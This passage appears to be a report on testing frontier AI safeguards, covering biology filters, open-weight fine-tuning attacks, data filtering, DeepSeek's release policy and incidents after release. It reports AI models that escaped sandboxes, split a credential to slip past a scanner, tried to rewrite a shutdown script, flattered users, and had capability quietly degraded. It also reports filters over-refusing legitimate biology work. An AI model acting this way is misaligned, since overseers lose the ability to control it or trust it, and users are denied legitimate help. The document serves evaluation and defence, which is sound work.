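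In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the newsletter writer thezvi defends the broad filter, arguing that without it the public would have had Opus for every request instead of Mythos. That is a good argument for programmers and accountants, but for biologists Fable 5 at launch was hardly better than no Fable 5. The filter identified the subject to block precisely but barely distinguished harmful requests from legitimate ones within that subject.

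This was mainly a choice of scope. The 2025 filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked only 0.05% of live requests because it targeted a narrow set of weapons-related content. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to catch much more, partly because it no longer trusted that blocking the narrow set would stop well-resourced attackers.

A separate measure caused more anger. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that Fable 5 would quietly give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters, but argues that a model that secretly becomes less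 capable can't be trusted. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible within about a day.

Lambert's distinction also matters for testing. Outsiders could count Fable 5's false positives in biology only because the service showed when it blocked a request. If a service secretly degrades its answers instead, users can't tell a filter's mistake from a bad answer, and nobody outside the company can measure the filter's error rate.

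### The August changes to the biology filter

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, rather than delay general access by weeks or months while it refined the filter. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

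In Anthropic's own tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help users with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and health professionals with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

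The 85% figure doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate. It attributes the drop in fallbacks to a better classifier, which is plausible given the retraining, but a higher threshold would also reduce fallbacks. Outsiders would need miss rates from before and after the change to check Anthropic's explanation.

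Later versions kept the same arrangement. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's filter had fewer false positives than Fable 5's at launch but was still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, describes a filter that still diverts many biology queries to Opus 5 and many cybersecurity queries to the older Opus 4.8. The page directs affected professionals to verification programmes.

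*Claude's Benchmark Problems* calls scores taken while the classifiers are on "a moving target" because Anthropic can retune the filter at any time. Error rates, including those from the giraffe test, can change for the same reason.

### BioTIER

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured both kinds of error across many models. The researchers, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had 15 specialists write 542 questions and sorted them by danger:

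| Tier | Questions | Content | Recommended access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens | Nobody except specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse, such as general virus engineering | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
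| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions close to the boundary | Everyone |

For a general user, a model should refuse the first two tiers and answer the third. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models each question ten times. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the smallest share of dangerous questions (5.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the largest (96.4%). Most models answered over 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 78.7%. Their mistakes clustered near the boundary between dangerous and harmless questions, which the test deliberately covers heavily, so these models would refuse far fewer questions in an ordinary biology course.

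The researchers retested four models on 2 July, some weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for dangerous questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless questions it answered had changed by no more than about two points. This pattern would be expected from a better filter rather than a lower threshold for refusal, and it is visible only because the test includes both kinds of question. The refusal rate for dangerous questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20, and stayed at about 95% for Claude Opus 4.8.

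The July version of Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Opus 4.8 on Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio because it wrongly refused at most about 4% of harmless questions, while Opus 4.8 wrongly refused more than 10%. But Gemini also answered about five times as many dangerous questions as Opus 4.8. Which filter is preferable depends on how much harm those answers could do. BioTIER does not measure this, because it records only whether a model gave the requested content, not whether the content was correct or useful.

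The test also found gaps that don't show up in an average. For each of the four best models, one theme in the most dangerous tier accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous questions the model answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question in that theme. A developer can fix a gap like this without making the rest of the filter broader.

The tiers give a developer a practical way to narrow a broad restriction. A virologist could get access to the middle tier without getting the first, and anyone could ask about proteins without verification. Marshall and colleagues concede that this requires reliable checks on people, which biology does not yet have. Users can share credentials, institutions differ in how well they supervise research, and verifying a person's identity does not establish what they intend to do.

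A strict filter on one company's model also prevents less harm if another company's model will answer the same questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave a substantive answer to 95.2% of the dangerous questions. Stricter filters can still help, because its answers may be worse than a frontier model's.

### What a single request cannot show

All of these tests assume that someone can label a request as harmful or legitimate, but often nobody can. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, so their requests can look just like those of someone who wants to harm people with it.

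If a harmful project needed ten plainly dangerous answers, and a filter independently caught 95% of such requests, an attacker with one try at each would almost never get all ten. Filters are therefore strong against novices, who need a lot of help. But the calculation fails if one jailbreak works on every request, if the attacker can keep trying, or if most of the project is ordinary science that no reasonable filter would block. BioTIER tests one question at a time, without jailbreaks or longer conversations, so it can't detect this last problem.

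A developer could respond by blocking the ordinary parts too, which was roughly the effect of Fable 5's first biology filter, or by looking at more than one request at a time. Anthropic requires business customers of its Mythos-class models to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. The stored traffic gives reviewers more evidence of intent than a classifier gets from one exchange, but they may find the pattern only after the user has the answers, and they can't see what the same person asked another company's model.

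## Tests of models that users can fine-tune or download

On a hosted service, filters guard a model that only its developer can change. Customers who can fine-tune or download the model may end up using a version that nobody has tested. Further training can remove a model's refusals, teach it new things, or change how it behaves in areas unrelated to the training. New tools or prompts can also change what a model does without any training. Even an accurate test of the released version may therefore not apply to the version an attacker uses.

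### Refusals are the easiest part to remove

In the 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues removed most of the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data weakened refusals, though by less, so a customer could weaken them by accident.

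One explanation is that refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually added only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training could remove it. They report that attackers could consistently undo existing protections against tampering within several hundred training steps (small updates to the model's weights).

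Developers of open-weight models used to report mainly how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That rate is almost no evidence of what a determined user would get from the model, because it describes only what a casual user would get at release.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model in unintended ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without disclosing the flaws. None of the examples concerned ethics or AI. The resulting model sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o never did.

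The researchers ran comparisons to find what caused the change. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a security class. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seems to have mattered more than the code itself. The altered model still refused many harmful requests that a jailbroken model would have answered, so a test that counted only refusals could have missed most of the problem.

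In another version, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger. An evaluator who did not know the trigger would have seen normal behavior, no matter how many questions they asked.

In follow-up work, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with other kinds of data, including bad medical advice, and in models with only half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in an affected model. Developers can apparently fix the problem easily once they notice it, but somebody has to test the fine-tuned model first.

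These experiments provide little evidence about whether fine-tuning makes a model better at building weapons. They are relevant to trusted access because a customer with a verified identity and an honest purpose could still produce a model that behaves badly towards its users.

### Testing the worst version

An evaluator can build and test the most dangerous version of a model that a capable user could make. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, which it calls malicious fine-tuning.

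The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the larger of the two models further by reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it for biology on specialist questions while it searched the web, and for cybersecurity on 264 hacking puzzles like AISI's flag tasks.

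The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The training made almost no difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the puzzles, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. Without hints, neither it nor the models OpenAI compared it with could complete any of the simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them.

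| Comparison model | Its condition in the test | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (closed) | Refusals removed for biology | One point better on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three; worse in cybersecurity |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking (open-weight) | No malicious fine-tuning | Generally the most capable in biology, but often only slightly |

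SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3, and it scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web search. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available to the public but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

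Part of that conclusion, that even the worst version stayed below OpenAI's "High" level of danger, rests on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below that level. But o3 had already matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test, and OpenAI was by then treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. Performing at o3's level was therefore less reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity, where OpenAI placed all of its models far below the threshold.

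The comparison between gpt-oss and rival open models depends on which models were available in August 2025. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the rival models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. This error is on the cautious side because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Comparing gpt-oss with downloadable models also has an advantage over comparing it with a hosted service, because a rival can't undermine the comparison later by withdrawing its model.

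This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. If each new open model is 5% more capable than the best one before it, no single release changes much, but after 15 releases the public has a model about twice as capable. Wallace and colleagues warn about this sequence and ask developers to consider absolute risk as well.

They also say their estimate could be too low because they used fairly little training data and simple scaffolds, and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. An attacker who tries these things next year will have the same weights and any methods invented by then.

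Few others could repeat the exercise. OpenAI had the training software, specialist data and a version of the model to work with before release, whereas an outside evaluator with a few days of black-box access has none of these. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists evaluating open-weight models under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

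A developer could make the worst version of a model less dangerous by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with documents about dual-use biology removed. They flagged possible documents using a list of suspicious terms, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

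On questions about biology related to weapons, the filtered models scored close to random guessing when they could not compare the possible answers. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text quickly undid the protection from the main rival method but had no effect on the filtered models.

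Filtering worked less well when the attacker supplied the missing information. A filtered model could answer the questions if someone gave it the relevant passage, as a search tool would. Adding a second protection helped, but no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage may not need the model much. This agrees with the result of the virology task in which novices who already had the key paper gained nothing from AI.

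Overcoming the resistance also costs fairly little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the computing cost of one such fine-tuning attack at about $50. Getting good data is a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection that had cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions. They think an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars to make a dangerous equivalent. A state or a well-funded group could afford that, but an isolated novice probably could not, and would also struggle to judge which documents to collect.

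The experiment used small models that were weak even for their size, and it measured dangerous knowledge only indirectly, through multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is a reason for caution about expecting the same result in larger models. OpenAI filtered out hazardous documents and also halved the data from several biology collections, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as a similar model trained without the halving. The two results don't contradict each other, because halving the data on a subject is much milder than removing it, but they suggest that a filter has to be thorough to work.

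Later research has produced mixed results. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) went beyond filtering and had a model unlearn medical text at intervals during its main training. To bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as after filtering alone. The figure comes from a one-billion-parameter model, and medicine was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

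Results are mixed for models trained on biological sequences instead of text. In the study of protein models, leaving out viral proteins specifically damaged performance on viral tasks, and did so more in larger models, which is encouraging for using the method on frontier models. Chan and colleagues describe a less encouraging result for Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. After other researchers fine-tuned it on 110 such viruses, it gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

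Filtering training data can remove knowledge from a model but apparently doesn't prevent bad conduct. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text did not reliably become harder to misuse, perhaps because a model doesn't need rare facts to be abusive. If finding software flaws is largely a matter of understanding code, filtering also couldn't do much about cyberattacks without making the model worse at programming. Filtering is most useful for removing specialised knowledge that few legitimate users need.

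For a hosted model, the ability to use dangerous information that was left out of training but supplied later could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a restricted database only for trusted users. Vetted virologists would get a knowledgeable assistant, while anyone else who jailbroke the model would get little dangerous information from it.

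### Fine-tuning on the developer's computers

A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights, so it can screen the customer's examples, test the altered model before handing over access, run classifiers on every later conversation, and delete the model if something goes wrong. Each customer's model is in effect a new release, but the developer doesn't have to predict everything that others might do to it.

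Screening the examples is the weakest of these measures. Betley's flawed code looked like ordinary bad programming. In the 2024 paper *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4 on data in which no single example looked harmful. The model then acted on harmful requests 99% of the time. The attack also evaded safety tests of the fine-tuned model and classifiers that screened its inputs and outputs.

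A developer is more likely to prevent malicious fine-tuning if it checks customers as well as their training data, and limits how much training unverified customers can buy. It can also try malicious fine-tuning itself through the same service, with the same screening, to see what an attacker could achieve. This test is narrower than the one OpenAI needed for gpt-oss because it has to cover only what the service permits. If the test misses something, the developer can still suspend the service.

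A developer can suspend hosted fine-tuning if a test turns out to be wrong, but it can't withdraw weights that users have already downloaded. A test that is good enough for hosted fine-tuning may therefore not be good enough for publishing weights.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its main models, adopted this distinction on 3 December 2026. It remains committed to open weights but now approves its online service and its downloads separately. Its risk policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

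程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes three levels. DeepSeek assigns a level in each area of risk by comparing the new model with others:

| Level | Ability in the area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed after the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against "red lines"; strict safeguards, preferably ones that last after release; staged release considered; approval by the company's ethics committee |
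| L3 | At or above the frontier | Not allowed unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin before the red line |

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will test every model intended for download without the filters of its online service. In a test that Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, carried out for DeepSeek, one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The downloaded model could therefore attempt this more than three times as often as a test of the online service alone would suggest.

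Switching off the filters is still a milder test than OpenAI's, because the refusals trained into the weights remain. Unless DeepSeek also fine-tunes its candidate models to be harmful, it will measure only what an attacker could get without fine-tuning them.

凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability. Removal would be the most targeted option, because other users would still get the model. But attackers have found removal after training the easiest to reverse, so DeepSeek would have to act during training to make it last.

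Comparing models area by area makes sense because a model that is mediocre overall may be outstanding at one dangerous task. But as with Toh and Jain's tiers, one high rating can be enough to withhold the whole model, since a developer can't release only the harmless parts of a model file.

A model's level can also fall without any change to the model. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that equals the closed frontier and withholds it because it is at L3. The frontier then advances, another company publishes an equally capable model, and DeepSeek's model falls to L2. When someone publishes a stronger one, it falls to L1. By the logic of marginal risk, withholding it would then achieve little, but the policy would reproduce the gradual climb that Wallace and colleagues warned about. Only the red lines could stop that climb, and they apply only from L2 upwards.

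Those red lines are hard for outsiders to inspect. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes DeepSeek as saying that they rest mainly on expert judgement. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own departments, who invite outside experts when they think it necessary. DeepSeek documents the safety margin internally. The policy is still a considerable change for the Chinese industry. According to the same report, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies came with published safety results.

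### What the open-weight lag means for closed models

Open-weight models from DeepSeek and its rivals limit how long a restriction on a closed model can be useful. In 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the American government on whether to restrict open weights. It found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to conclude that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance and act when a model crossed them. It also acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this for many of the risks.

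NTIA's most useful idea was the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, tests of the closed model show what downloadable models will soon be able to do. After that, it is too late to restrict open weights, because copies of a model with that ability are already circulating.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. A year earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had cited a general lag of 6 to 12 months, but from studies that measured different things, so the gap may not have shrunk. If AISI is also right that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones can.

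At this rate, a company that restricts a closed model for a year would keep the model's cyber abilities out of general circulation for only the first 4 to 7 months. After that, an attacker could download a similar model without any filter, while the closed model's honest customers would still face its restrictions. Those customers could download the similar model too, but many would lack the computers or staff to run it. The restriction's benefit therefore fades faster than its burden on honest customers, and a developer that never retests open models will tend to keep its restrictions for too long.

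Software companies can still use a few months to find and repair flaws, and those flaws stay repaired when attackers get the same tools. Biology offers fewer quick repairs. The American DNA screening policy takes 11 months to go from adoption to full effect, which is longer than the cyber lag. The biological lag may be no longer than the cyber lag, since OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests about four months after o3 came out.

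Good evidence also takes longer to gather than downloadable models take to match closed ones. Results from the trial near Boston took almost six months to appear. Officials who waited for a similar trial of a closed model would probably get the results only after people could download a model with the same ability.

The real delay could be longer than the lag in test scores, because an open model may do well on tests and still be less reliable in a real attack, and a large one needs expensive hardware. Restrictions on closed models will also provide more time if DeepSeek withholds its L3 models and other developers do the same. The Bulgarian report mentions that Alibaba and Tencent have already released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. However, one capable developer that keeps publishing would remove that extra time, and NTIA recognised that the United States could not prevent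 such publication alone.

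## How behaviour and capability change after release

A model can do more, or behave differently, a few months after its developer tested it, even if its users don't fine-tune it. Users connect it to better software, pay for more computing time, or keep it working for longer than the testers did. The developer also keeps updating it, sometimes without changing its name.

### Better scaffolds and tools

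Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such gains in their 2023 paper *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*. They reviewed techniques applied to a finished model, including tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and ways of choosing the best of several answers. For each technique, they estimated the increase in training compute needed to improve test scores by the same amount. The estimated increase was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for some.

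The estimates come from published results on particular tests, so a fivefold gain on one task doesn't make a model better at everything. They are also old, and developers now build many of these techniques into their models, which probably leaves less for outsiders to add. Still, GPT-4 Turbo's large jump in the buffer-overflow test came entirely from a better scaffold. Anyone with ordinary paid access can write a scaffold, and the developer may never see it.

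### More computing time per task

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested how computing time affects progress through The Last Ones, its simulated company network, by giving the same models different token budgets. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. Each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same number of steps, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

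An attacker needs more money to get this gain, but no extra skill. A score therefore means little without the token budget used to achieve it. If a model completes 16 steps with 100 million tokens, the claim that it cannot finish the range is a guess about what it would do with a billion. A developer can keep a result valid for longer by capping what a customer may spend on one task, although an attacker could try to divide the work among several accounts.

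### The developer's own updates

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought these changes had together weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy.

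The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, and a trial based on whether users like a model will tend to reward flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the numbers were favourable. It later promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

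The missing test would have taken little effort, and OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems. The failure is therefore weak evidence that tests can't catch such changes. It is stronger evidence that a developer that reruns only its usual tests after an update will miss what those tests don't cover. Refusals can change just as quietly, as GPT-5.5's did between the two BioTIER runs.

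### Long conversations

Many safety tests send a model one prompt and grade one answer. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers tests of how a model behaves when it could contribute to harm, not tests of what it can do. It warns that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

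In Anthropic's example of a romance scam, a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner and asks a series of questions that each look harmless. Only the whole conversation reveals that the user is looking for vulnerable people to defraud. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, so that the conversation can go differently every time. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate. Anthropic also wants evaluators to count unnecessary refusals, since a model that refused every question about suicide would score well on refusals but wouldn't help people in a crisis.

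Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the network company Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks spread over some 1,400 conversations. About 3% of the single prompts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, compared with nearly 25% of the multi-turn attacks. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were about 18% and 73%. For Anthropic's models, they were in the low single digits for single prompts and between 11% and 16% for multi-turn attacks.

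Part of the increase may come from giving the attacker more tries. Cisco's totals average about five attacks per conversation. If a model independently failed on 2.7% of messages, five messages would produce at least one failure 13% of the time, which is about half of GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro gives 63%, which is most of its measured rate. But repetition can't explain why Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts, with the lowest multi-turn rate at about 8%. The two sets of attacks must differ in other ways too, so neither score can replace the other.

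A user's choice of settings can also change how often a model fails. Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its multi-turn failure rate from 88%.

Long conversations can make a model less competent as well as less careful. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes tests in which Philippe Laban and his team spread the details of a task over several messages instead of giving them all at once. Performance fell by up to a third in recent models. An attacker who spreads a request over several messages may therefore get a worse answer, and a test that counts only whether the model complied would then overstate the danger.

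### OpenAI's long-horizon model

The same problem is more serious when a model works alone for hours or days. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the model behaved in limited internal use, including behaviour that the company's deployment tests had not captured.

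In one incident, OpenAI gave the model a public contest task, which was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox was supposed to prevent this, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model worked for about an hour until it found a hole in the sandbox, then published its submission.

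In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which it wasn't supposed to see, and tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential in pieces and reassembled it later. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

Controls that approve or block one action at a time are a poor defence here, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads somewhere the user would never have approved. OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

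- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which its models had been bad at.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.
- It made sessions easier for users to inspect.

When the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews what happened and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. That is reasonable when the user is an employee whose model has misbehaved, but it would not protect against a customer who wanted the harmful result.

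OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

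OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but the replay was an easy test because it used the same incidents that had shaped the new safeguards. The model also might not have attempted the same misbehaviour a second time.

### What a test before use could have found

OpenAI correctly concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, but some of these failures were of foreseeable kinds. A tester could have found that the model forgot its instructions by giving it a rule at the start of a task and checking hours later whether it still followed it. The GitHub incident happened during an evaluation of research skill. A safety test with conflicting instructions and a deliberately flawed sandbox could have revealed the same tendency if it had run for more than an hour. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic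 Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes a later test of roughly this kind, in which stating the sandbox's rules in the instructions cut rule-breaking from 21–32% of cases to about 2% or less.

The disguised credential would have been harder to catch in testing. A test could have included a scanner and a tempting secret, but evaluators who graded each action separately might still have passed the model. The attempt to stop every process would have been harder still to catch, because it followed from an accident in which earlier commands got stuck and every new one hung. Nobody would think to write a test for each accident of this kind, but they happen in real work.

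OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes two ways to make testing before release more like real use. The company replays past conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model continue them while another model simulates the tool responses. It also gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. In one study, models that often reasoned about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but the models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. A behavioural test may therefore rank models correctly even when its absolute rates are wrong. This makes it useful for comparing an update with its predecessor, but much less useful for deciding whether the predecessor was safe enough.

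### The limits of isolated test environments

Evaluators use sandboxes to observe dangerous behaviour without letting it cause harm. In July 2026, agents driven by OpenAI models escaped an evaluation sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI said the main model involved was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

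On 18 November, OpenAI described its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to escape, so that it can find weaknesses before they are exploited. Even so, on 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The company does not claim that its environments are now impossible to breach.

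Isolating the test sandbox more strictly makes an evaluation safer but less like real use. Ryan reports that, after its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that gave models internet access. That was prudent, but testing a model offline doesn't establish how it will behave when it has internet access.

OpenAI requires a model and its safeguards to pass one review before the model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Each move also gives the model wider access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* notes that employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's code and internal systems, and that OpenAI then relies more heavily on monitoring and on the model's good behaviour. Each review therefore relies partly on evidence from a setting where the model had less access than it is about to get.

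### When developers have to test again

The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) observed that new capabilities and risks can appear while a model is in use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations, including tests after deployment, among the topics that developers' policies usually cover.

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must update their safety report on a model when they have reason to think that their argument for accepting its risk no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing time, a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents, and new findings that cast doubt on the original tests. Developers that change a model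 deliberately in such a way must finish a new assessment before offering the changed model.

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under the framework, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and will revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk.

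Triggers like these are better than a fixed schedule alone, but someone has to notice when one occurs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its capability thresholds, calls for a new assessment when an incremental update brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. OpenAI can discover such an increase only by testing the update, so in practice it needs a quick test for every update and a thorough one when the quick test shows a change. The quick test must also be broad, or OpenAI will repeat the mistake it made with GPT-4o.

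Changes that customers make are easier to miss. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in computing power. By Davidson's estimates, one good technique could improve a model more than that increase would, yet it might have gone untested for up to six months.

### Releasing in stages

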